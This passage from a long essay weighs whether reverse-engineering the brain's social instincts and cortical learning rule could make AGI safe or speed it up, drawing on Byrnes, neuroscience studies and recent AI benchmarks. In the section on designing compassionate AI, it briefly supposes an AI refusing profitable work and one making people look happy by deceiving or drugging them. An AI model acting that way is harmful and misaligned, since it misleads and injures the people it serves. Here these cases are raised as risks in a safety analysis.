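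Attention helps these circuits learn the right connections. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a pop star, the brainstem forces their attention onto the spider. The circuits then link the alarm to spiders rather than to the pop star.

The same machinery could detect what someone else feels. One circuit learns from a person's own experience that the idea of stress goes with real stress in the body. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly ignores its own body. If the idea of stress is active then, it probably concerns the other person, so the steering subsystem can treat the circuit's output as a reading of how that person feels.

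Byrnes then adds a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much the encounter matters. In simplified form:

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

The same circuit produces both compassion and spite. Suppose importance is 1 and the other person seems to be in pain, which counts as −0.6. If that person is a friend, with friendliness at 0.5, the reward is −0.3 and the pain is unpleasant to think about. If the person is an enemy, with friendliness at −0.5, the reward is +0.3 and the pain is pleasant to think about.

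Byrnes thinks the circuit also makes people want to be liked. It is especially active when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, which is when that person is thinking about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular. He is confident about the detectors and the predicting circuits, but calls his examples of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

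### What animals show

Experiments on mice support the general idea that innate circuits drive social behaviour. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the hypothalamus involved in loneliness. Isolation creates an unpleasant state that makes a mouse seek company and interact more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit in the hypothalamus, which combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating.

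Rats also help each other. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites one experiment in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a second in which they freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes points out that this behavior doesn't require his circuit. Perhaps happy rats make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding.

Songbirds provide better evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note matches the memory better than expected, and less when the match is worse than expected. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Matching that particular song became rewarding even though the bird's genes could not have contained it.

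None of this shows how human compassion works. The human hypothalamus is too small to see easily with fMRI, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *understanding control instinctive behaviour*, so researchers can't simply repeat the mouse studies in people.

### What a designer could do with the answer

A designer could write a reward function with simple detectors for people, add circuits that extend those detectors to learned ideas, and reward the AI when people seem to be doing well. Byrnes wants to edit the human version of this reward function before installing it. For example, keeping friendliness positive in the equation above would remove spite. Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts to see which circuits cause the differences.

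Mineault and colleagues think other human drives could help too. Many of them weaken as they are satisfied, as thirst does. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI built to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. An AI whose drives weakened like thirst would gain less and less from each extra paperclip, so it would have less reason to do this.

The obvious objection is that people with these instincts still fight wars and exploit each other. Mineault and colleagues answer that designers should copy only the good parts, but those may be hard to separate from the bad. An AI with Byrnes's circuit might still crave approval after its designers had removed the spite. It might also learn to make people look happy by deceiving or drugging them. And human instincts evolved among creatures of roughly equal power, so they have never had to restrain anything as powerful as a superintelligence.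 Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

Developers would also have to keep using a safe design while competing with each other. In the experiments by Preble and colleagues, the heavy noise that worked best against strong attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and a company in a race might not accept that loss. A compassionate AI might refuse profitable work. If the code for compassion is as short as Byrnes suspects, adding it would take little effort. But he also expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford a brain-like AGI, and some of them might leave the code out.

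The work on social instincts matters most if AGI is brain-like. Marblestone says that if LLMs reach AGI without continual learning or a separate model of the world, Byrnes's account of the brain will be of little use for AI safety.

### Which projects would also reveal how the cortex learns

Two of the roadmap's other proposals aim at general abilities. One would build large software models of human reasoning, and the other would train agents on a series of tasks modelled on evolution. Both could make AI more capable without the cortex's learning rule. The table sorts the main projects only by the risk that they would help someone copy the cortex.

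| Project | Does it need the cortex's learning rule? | Could it help someone find the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying robust vision | No, only the responses of mature neurons | Somewhat, through large recordings of cortex |
| Tuning models on fMRI scans | No | Very little, since each point averages tens of thousands of neurons |
| Reading artificial networks | No | Yes, if neuroscientists use the tools on brains |
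| Emulating a person | Yes, at least well enough to reproduce it | Yes |
| Finding what the cortex learns to optimise | It is part of what they are looking for | Yes |
| Finding innate social rewards | Only how rewards and attention affect it | A little |

The last two rows both come from the roadmap's proposal to infer the brain's "loss functions", the goals that guide its learning. Byrnes would want to keep the two rows separate, because the innate reward for helping a friend belongs to the steering subsystem, while the error that the visual cortex reduces as it learns to see is part of the cortical algorithm.

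Researchers have made little progress on the cortical half by comparing artificial networks with brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores on nine sets of recordings had barely changed in six years. In one language study, networks that predicted the next word and networks that translated German into English matched brain activity equally well, so researchers could not tell from the match which goal the brain uses.

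Work on social instincts carries less of this risk, but still some. Byrnes's account depends on the brainstem controlling attention and turning learning up or down in the cortex. Someone building a brain-like AGI would also want to know how that control works.

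## The case that neuroscience hardly changes the pace of AI

Brain research can speed up AI only if AI developers use it, and many people in both fields doubt that they do. These skeptics think AI improves because companies buy more computing power, collect more data and solve engineering problems, and that hardly any of this work depends on discoveries about the cortex. If they are right, publishing a theory of the cortex would do little harm, Byrnes's preferred order of research would do little good, and restrictions on brain research would slow medicine without any benefit.

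### The bitter lesson

People who hold this view often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision spent years building human knowledge into their programs, and each time a more general method outperformed those programs once it had enough computing power. The notes to *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, a 2026 podcast interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, summarize this as "big data crushes every algorithmic invention", which is a stronger claim than Sutton's.

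Neuroscience also moves slowly. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that AI on digital computers will be "paced by Moore's Law, whereas neuroscience will continue to slowly drift forward". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The article also points out that artificial networks can use a wider range of mathematical operations than living ones, so an engineer who used only the operations neurons perform would give up useful tools.

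But Sutton was warning against building human knowledge into AI systems. A learning algorithm copied from the cortex would be a general method that acquires its own knowledge, which is what he recommends. He also said in a 2025 interview that LLMs are a dead end because they don't learn from experience as they go along. His lesson is therefore not a reason to ignore the brain's learning rule. A better reason would be that AI has so far progressed without borrowing from the brain, though people disagree about whether that is true.

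### Artificial neurons and networks that see

Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, has concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that most of the ideas went from AI to neuroscience. Two papers give neuroscience more credit. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), whose lead author co-founded DeepMind after a doctorate in neuroscience, credits the brain with a large part of modern AI. It argues that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any do. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Gershman reached his conclusion after going through several of the same examples.

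Nobody disputes that neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the nervous system when they described the first artificial neurons in 1943, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed in 1958 how a network of them could learn from corrections. But the method underlying backpropagation, which later made networks with many layers practical, came from the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, who published it in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. Hassabis and his co-authors credit neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with being the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for intelligence, not with inventing it.

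Computer vision is the standard example of AI borrowing successfully from neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex each responded to light in one small part of the cat's view. Kunihiko Fukushima drew on their work in 1980 to design a network whose units each covered a small patch of a picture and passed their results to units that detected more complex shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. Such networks, called convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision after one won a major image-recognition contest in 2012.

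Neuroscience had the idea first, but Gershman objects that the engineers got the biology wrong in a way that helped them. A convolutional network uses identical copies of each detector all over the picture. Hubel and Wiesel's cells were not identical, and the patches they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Using identical detectors requires far fewer weights. A detector that covers a patch of 5 × 5 units needs 25 weights. Putting a different detector at each of 100 × 100 positions would take 250,000 weights, while 10,000 copies of one detector share the same 25.

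Engineers have since found that they can do without convolution. In 2020 researchers at Google cut pictures into squares and fed the squares to a transformer, much as an LLM takes in words. With enough training pictures, the transformer did as well as the best convolutional networks. The idea from the cat's cortex helped most while data and computing were scarce, and scale later made up for its absence. Gershman once suggested that a new Harvard institute for brain-inspired AI should limit its computing to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the institute did not adopt the limit.

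### Rewards and replay

Temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate of future reward towards the one that follows it, has a more complicated history. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used a version of it in 1959 in a program that learned to play draughts by adjusting its score for a position to agree better with its score a few moves later. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto worked out the general method in the late 1970s and the 1980s, while also trying to explain how animals learn.

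Hassabis and his co-authors stress the part that animal research played in the development of temporal-difference learning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food. If a light then regularly comes on before the bell, the dog starts to respond to the light too, although the light has never come directly before food. Temporal-difference learning explains this because the value of the light moves towards the value of the bell. Gershman compared two of Sutton and Barto's publications on such experiments, from 1981 and 1990. They drew on largely the same animal data, but only the second used temporal-difference learning. He infers that Sutton and Barto did not get the algorithm from the data, but had to work out the mathematical problem before they could explain the animals' behaviour.

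The link to dopamine came later still. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. Once a monkey had learned that a signal always preceded the juice, they fired at the signal, and if the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the error signal in temporal-difference learning. A monkey that expects a reward of 1 and gets 0 has an error of −1, which explains the drop. AI had supplied the theory for a discovery about the brain. It did so again in 2020, when a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that some dopamine neurons in mice reflect higher predictions of reward than others. This matched a method that AI researchers had devised three years earlier to predict a range of possible rewards instead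 of an average.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Hassabis and his co-authors use "neuroscience" in the widest sense, which includes psychology, but someone can study how dogs respond to bells without knowing that neurons exist. AI has drawn heavily on neuroscience if psychology counts, but in the narrower sense that excludes it, neuroscience got more from temporal-difference learning than it contributed. The narrower sense matters more for the question of restrictions, because nobody proposes to stop experiments on how animals respond to rewards.

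Replay is the clearest case in which the credit usually given to neuroscience is doubtful. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games. It stored earlier moments of play and kept training on random samples of them. Hassabis and his co-authors say this technique was "directly inspired" by theories that the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them later, so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat the day's patterns during sleep. Neuroscientists still have some claim to the idea, because David Marr had proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus passes memories to the cortex in sleep.

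DeepMind's program depended heavily on replay, wherever the idea came from. In the game Breakout, it scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without. A year later, however, DeepMind trained agents without replay by running many copies of a game at once, which no animal could do. This gave the network an equally varied mix of experiences.

### Attention

Transformers depend on a mechanism called attention, which lets a network use information from the earlier words relevant to the current one. The network scores each earlier word for relevance and turns the scores into proportions. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula (raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total) gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then adds up information from the three words in those proportions.

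Psychologists and neuroscientists studied attention long before AI researchers did, and Hassabis and his co-authors point to networks that processed a picture in a series of glimpses, much as the eye does. The attention mechanism in LLMs has a different source. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced it with two colleagues in 2014 for machine translation, recalled in an email that Andrej Karpathy published ten years later that he had been thinking of translation exercises at school, when his eyes went back and forth between the two texts. The idea drew on human behavior, but he knew of that behavior from his own experience rather than from neuroscience. Even Zador and colleagues describe the brain's influence here as loose.

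The two kinds of attention also do nearly opposite jobs. A person attends to one thing because the brain can't process everything in detail, whereas a standard transformer compares every word with all the words before it. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons in each attention unit, so the design makes sense only on a machine with plenty of computing power.

### What the record says about the next discovery

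The machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience, according to Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, who traced citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found a growing but narrow connection, in which AI takes mostly classical concepts from neuroscience and neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI. Olin-Ammentorp, who works in brain-inspired computing, also grants in *More than MACs* (2025) that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biology.

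Two replies to Duarte appear on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page. According to one, citations miss the ideas that people carried from one field to the other. The other points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by the brain, and to design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of brains. Such parallels don't prove borrowing, as Lin's version of replay shows. The point about people is stronger. Hassabis is one example, and researchers still move from neuroscience to AI. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* describes a researcher, Battista, who used to study how the brain chooses what to eat for dinner and now works on the networks that recommend posts at Meta. But if neuroscience contributes mainly by training clever people, withholding papers about the cortex would make little difference.

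Zador and his co-authors, who include Hawkins, Chklovskii, Marblestone and Sussillo, accept that AI now borrows much less from neuroscience than it used to, and that what it does borrow is often decades old. They see this as a missed opportunity and blame it partly on a shortage of people who know both fields. Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first paper and LeCun's digit reader, and another 23 before convolutional networks took over computer vision. If a theory of the cortex took as long to reach AI, it could hardly affect when AGI arrives.

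It might not take that long, because companies such as Flourish employ neuroscientists and AI researchers together to shorten the delay. They are also looking for a complete learning algorithm, which is much bigger than a hint about wiring. AI researchers have never got one from neuroscience, because neuroscientists have never found one. The past record is good evidence that the next ordinary paper about the cortex won't speed up AI much, but it is much weaker evidence about the kind of discovery Byrnes fears.

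The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Gershman thinks engineers should look for convergence, because an algorithm that they invent and neuroscientists then find in the brain is probably on the right track. Hassabis and his co-authors list the same benefit, which they call validation. One of those co-authors, Christopher Summerfield, joined Gershman on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, where the host said the two had "slightly different but overlapping answers". A caption in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an October interview with Sussillo, also leaves room for both views. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, but that neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term.

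### Do ordinary models end up like brains?

Engineers might be finding the brain's methods without trying to. When they train a network to recognise pictures, its first layer usually learns to detect edges at various angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) suggests that transformers may be accidental models of the brain. If so, a theory of the cortex might give AI developers few methods they don't already use.

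To test this for language, researchers check whether a model's internal activity can predict a person's brain activity:

1. People read or hear sentences while a scanner records activity in many small volumes of the brain.
2. The researchers give the same sentences to a language model and note the output of every unit in one layer.
3. For each small volume of brain, they find the weighted sum of those outputs that best fits the recording.
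4. They use the same weights to predict the response to sentences they had held back, and calculate the correlation between the prediction and the recording.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation and divide the model's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.32 and a model reaches 0.24, its score is 75%. With that ceiling, a model that scored 100% would account for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

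Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 language models in this way. The best came close to 100% on two sets of recordings and did much worse on a third. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better. Even untrained networks did surprisingly well, which suggested something about the transformer's design was already brain-like.

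Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three sets of recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found much simpler explanations, especially for the set in which people read short passages. The earlier tests had held back sentences at random, so the training data often included neighbouring sentences from the same passage. Scanner signals change slowly. If a spot in the brain measured 0.6 for the first sentence and 0.8 for the third, 0.7 is a good guess for the second, and making that guess requires no knowledge of language. A feature that recorded only closeness in time outperformed the language models and accounted for most of what they had explained.

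They then held back whole stretches of text, which removed this shortcut, and the untrained networks explained nothing beyond the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. For trained models, length, position and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, once the researchers had replaced each pronoun with the thing it referred to. Context and sentence structure added a little. Some real similarity remains, but it is far from showing that LLMs process language as people do.

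The match also seems to stop growing as models improve. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed models of eight sizes through their training. Their similarity to the brain's language areas rose mainly while they were learning the rules of language, and was less related to the knowledge and reasoning they acquired later. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement no longer came with a closer match. This may be due more to the language areas than to the models, since people do much of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain.

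In vision, the match between artificial networks and the brain may be getting worse. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks grew more similar to primate vision as they improved, but that this similarity has levelled off or declined as networks match or exceed human accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity*, the 2025 study that found a poor match between robust networks and monkey cortex, also found that the match worsened as networks got better at a standard image test.

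The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. Either answer weakens the case that copying the cortex would speed up AI. If models do converge on the brain's methods, engineers are finding those methods on their own. If they don't, AI has reached its present abilities by some other route, though the cortex may still contain a method that engineers haven't found, as Byrnes believes.

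### Grid cells nobody designed

Grid cells, which Hawkins made central to his theory, have set off a similar argument. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and direction. Some of the network's units developed the triangular firing pattern of a real rat's grid cells. It seemed that any good solution would include such units.

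Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned to track position, but only about a tenth developed anything like grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended mainly on how the researchers had coded the right answer. They did not appear in networks that had to report plain coordinates, or in networks that had to reproduce place cells (hippocampal cells that fire in one location) with a realistic, single-peaked response. They did appear when the researchers gave each artificial place cell a ring of inhibition around its peak and chose the widths carefully. Schaeffer and his co-authors concluded that the designers had, in effect, put the grid cells in.

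Ben Sorscher and colleagues at Stanford, whose earlier networks were among those criticized, replied that their mathematical theory had predicted which settings would produce grids and which would not, so the failures confirmed the theory. Neither side doubts that a network can track its position without grid cells. This supports Byrnes's suspicion that engineers have little reason to copy Hawkins's location codes.

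### Have LLMs stalled?

If LLMs reach superintelligence, understanding how the cortex works will make little difference to when it arrives. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says LLMs won't get there, "not soon, not ever", however much developers add to them. He also says people will find out quite soon.

To explain how a simple and valuable idea could go unfound for decades, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize. To the objection that someone would surely have proved it if companies had spent billions on it, as they have on AI, he answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." The example is now dated, because a proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026. His logical point still holds, since the hypothesis dates from 1859 and there was a proof to find all along. But he also expected LLMs to remain research aids comparable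 to Google, which is hard to maintain about systems that solve problems like this. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes another case from September, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used its public model GPT-6 Astra to formalise and check it.

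Mathematics is only one kind of thinking, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Byrnes says LLMs lack. It puts an AI into small, unfamiliar worlds without instructions, and the AI has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the worlds and the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard test, and on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person.

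Scores have risen since. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard test and 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard test. Nobody has a theory of the cortex, so none of these gains came from one.

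These results also count against a prediction that Zador and his co-authors made in 2022. They thought most of the work of building general AI would be matching the perception and movement of animals, and that going from there to human-level intelligence would be a considerably smaller step. They proposed, for example, that an artificial beaver should build a dam in a way that nobody could tell from how a real beaver does it. But AI has reached the frontier of mathematics first. Brain research may still have more to offer robots than it has offered LLMs.

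ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. But in September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

They are wrong by Byrnes's test, which is whether an AI can build a billion-dollar business with no human help. He says that if people were like today's AIs, they could do narrow parts of such a project, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the next task. Nobody has reported an AI building such a business on its own. That is weak evidence so far, since even very successful founders usually need several years, and the models that might manage it are only months old. Ordinary computer work is not solved either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on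 the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The three scores aren't strictly comparable, because each depends on how hard the designers made the test.

Byrnes also finds continual learning missing from LLMs, since their weights stay fixed in ordinary use. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, with the same weights, when the set-up preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model could therefore learn an unfamiliar world well enough to master it without changing its weights, but only when its earlier reasoning was preserved.

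Byrnes can reply that a small puzzle world is much easier to keep track of than a company or a new science, which people learn over months or years. His forecast now depends on whether better memory can let AI learn things that large. If it can, AI will probably reach superintelligence without drawing on the cortex. Otherwise, developers will have a strong reason to look for a different way of learning, and they might take far more interest in the brain than they have for the past thirty years.

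## Is there one cortical algorithm simple enough to copy?

Developers could get a better way of learning from the cortex only if it contains something people can copy. Hawkins thinks it does. He believes that every part of the cortex learns in much the same way, that it has to learn nearly everything it does, and that its learning rule is simple. Any of these beliefs could be false while the others are true. A cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch, as Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, but copying it would take a very long time. A uniform cortex could also follow a rule too complicated for anyone to work out.

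### Mountcastle's common principle

According to The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, Mountcastle suggested in 1978 that the whole neocortex works in the same basic way. On this view, a visual area differs from an auditory one mainly in what it connects to. He was more cautious in his 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, where he wrote that circuits within one large division of the cortex share a basic design, but circuits in different divisions may differ in their cells, connections and even "mode of neuronal processing".

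Since the late nineteenth century, when Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew neurons, neuroscientists have suspected that the cortex repeats one fundamental circuit. Douglas and Martin (2007) reported that many partial descriptions of this circuit existed but that the circuit itself had "proved elusive". The best evidence for Mountcastle's idea comes from animals and people whose cortex received unusual input from the start of life.

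### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A ferret's brain is so immature at birth that surgeons can redirect the fibres from its eyes. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eyes grew into it instead, and the auditory cortex then developed with visual signals.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets for a feature typical of visual cortex. Visual neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle form patches. In some places the patches meet at a point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had both patches and pinwheels, and its neurons were as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets. But the arrangement was cruder than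 in normal visual cortex, with larger, less regular patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. The long connections within the rewired cortex had also changed to a pattern between those of normal auditory and normal visual cortex.

The layout of the whole area also matched the new input. Auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map of pitch, from low to high. In the rewired ferrets it had a two-dimensional map of the retina, according to *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*.

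Neurons can respond to light without giving an animal the experience of seeing. To test whether the ferrets saw, the laboratory rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. The researchers trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal half and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired half could detect. The ferrets went left, though they should have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound. Their vision through the rewired pathway was less sharp than normal.

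The input clearly determines much of what a piece of sensory cortex becomes. We would expect this if the whole cortex shared a single learning rule, but also if only the sensory areas shared one. The cruder map could mean that auditory cortex has different innate settings, or that the signal from the eyes was poorer after passing through a part of the thalamus that normally handles sound.

### Language in the visual cortex

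*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence about language and mathematics from people blind from birth. Their visual cortex responds to speech, and more strongly to meaningful words and grammatically complex sentences. Those with more activity there also do better on grammar tasks. The same cortex is active when they do spoken mathematics, and the activity depends on how hard the problem is.

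One explanation is that the cortex starts out able to do many jobs, and that when no signals arrive from the eyes, input from areas involved in language and reasoning takes over. If so, the effect should be stronger in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, and several studies of language and mathematics have found that it is.

A rival explanation is that each area has a fixed job but can do it with information from any sense. In blind people, an area that sighted people use to see motion responds to moving sounds and touches, and the area for faces responds when they feel a face with their hands. The theory accounts well for these cases, but much less well for the response of blind people's visual cortex to grammar, which is nothing like what that cortex normally processes.

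Tamar Makin and John Krakauer doubt that any of this shows a piece of cortex taking on a new kind of work. They want evidence of a new input, a new local computation, and a useful behaviour that depends on both. Blindness might only amplify the weak signals that everyone's visual cortex receives from other senses. Xiao and colleagues consider the standard reasonable but think amplification can't explain why activity changes with task difficulty. Some evidence also suggests that behaviour depends on this cortex. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from early in life, who lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

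*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* used brain scans of 475 babies about two weeks old to study how the visual cortex starts out. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas follows activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement more closely than activity in the frontal cortex. In blind adults it is the other way round. The babies' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults more, while their primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes arrive, was in between. Blind adults also have specific links between language areas at the front and back of the brain, which the babies lacked. Sight may therefore create part of the normal adult arrangement, though the study can't rule out that the brain would mature this way without experience.

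### What the cell atlases found

The main evidence against uniformity comes from atlases that classify cells by which genes are active in them. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) examined more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex. They sorted the cells into 24 broad classes and found every class in all eight areas. Even the motor cortex, which has no visible layer 4, contained neurons of the layer 4 type.

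The proportions varied widely between areas. Layer 4 neurons made up 3% to 30% of the excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire), and a class of layer 5 neurons that sends signals out of the cortex ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The primary visual cortex stood out most, with more than twice the usual ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons and several finer types of neuron that occurred nowhere else.

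The evidence from monkeys is also mixed. *Single cell spatial transcriptome reveals cell type organization* found 264 cell types across 143 regions of macaque cortex, in proportions that differ by region. In *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied over 25 million macaque neurons and found that more than three quarters are in distinct clusters, where different cell types tend to work together. The researchers suggest that similar mechanisms operate across the cortex.

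Byrnes thinks of the differences between areas as settings, much as an engineer can use the same learning rule in a wide network and a narrow one, or make one part learn faster than another. He also points out that the six-layered neocortex changes gradually into older cortex with three layers. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, he says, the tissue in between would have to run some useful mixture of them, which is hard to imagine. The marmoset atlas *MCCSTA* supports him only in part, because it found both gradual and abrupt changes in gene activity at the borders between areas.

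Some neurons exist only in the primary visual cortex, and they are harder to explain as a different setting of one shared algorithm. Yet in blind people this area also responds during tasks unrelated to sight, so these cells don't seem to restrict it to vision. The atlases leave open whether the cortex uses one algorithm, because they record which cells are present and not how their synapses change. Knowing whether two areas have the same cells therefore doesn't tell us whether they share a learning rule.

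### Does the cortex start out useless?

Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it cannot do anything useful for the animal until it has learned to. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has said in an interview that he shares this view, and Byrnes expects that Hawkins would mostly agree.

Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists expect built-in modules instead. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, and others in a related school think children learn from so few examples because they are born with rough ideas about objects and other people's goals. Others compare evolution to pretraining an LLM, and think a baby's cortex needs only some further adjustment. Anthony Zador, who wants AI to borrow more from neuroscience, has a similar view. He says in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that people have circuits "primed and ready to learn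 language".

These views make different predictions about newborns. If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce everything useful that a newborn does without learning, and a baby born without a cortex should at first behave much like any other. If the cortex has innate modules, it should respond usefully to faces or solid objects before the baby has had a chance to learn about them. If evolution pretrains the cortex, the cortex should perform passably at birth on the tasks our ancestors faced, then improve quickly with little experience.

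Byrnes gives three reasons why these predictions are hard to test. First, the reported behaviour may not be real. Two respected books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Second, the baby may have learned the behaviour, since a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds and may also have learned some things in the womb. Third, even if the behaviour is innate, it is hard to tell which part of the brain produces it.

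The evidence on movement favours Byrnes. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Babies with hydranencephaly, a rare condition that leaves them with almost no cortex, often suck, cry and move so normally that doctors notice nothing at first.

The evidence on faces is more divided. In 2019 Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded brain activity in babies one to four days old and found that the cortex responded more strongly to simple face-like patterns than to similar patterns that didn't look like faces. This fits poorly with Byrnes's view. But the response doesn't show that the cortex was doing anything useful with the pattern, and the babies had already seen some faces. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without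 seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas, so whatever evolution had put in place was not enough to produce them without experience of faces.

An ability can be universal in a species and still depend on learning. If all members start with the same learning rule and similar drives, and grow up in similar surroundings, they will learn many of the same things. Nativists therefore can't prove their case just by listing abilities that all people share.

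### What fits in a genome

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome contains 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where every synapse leads would need

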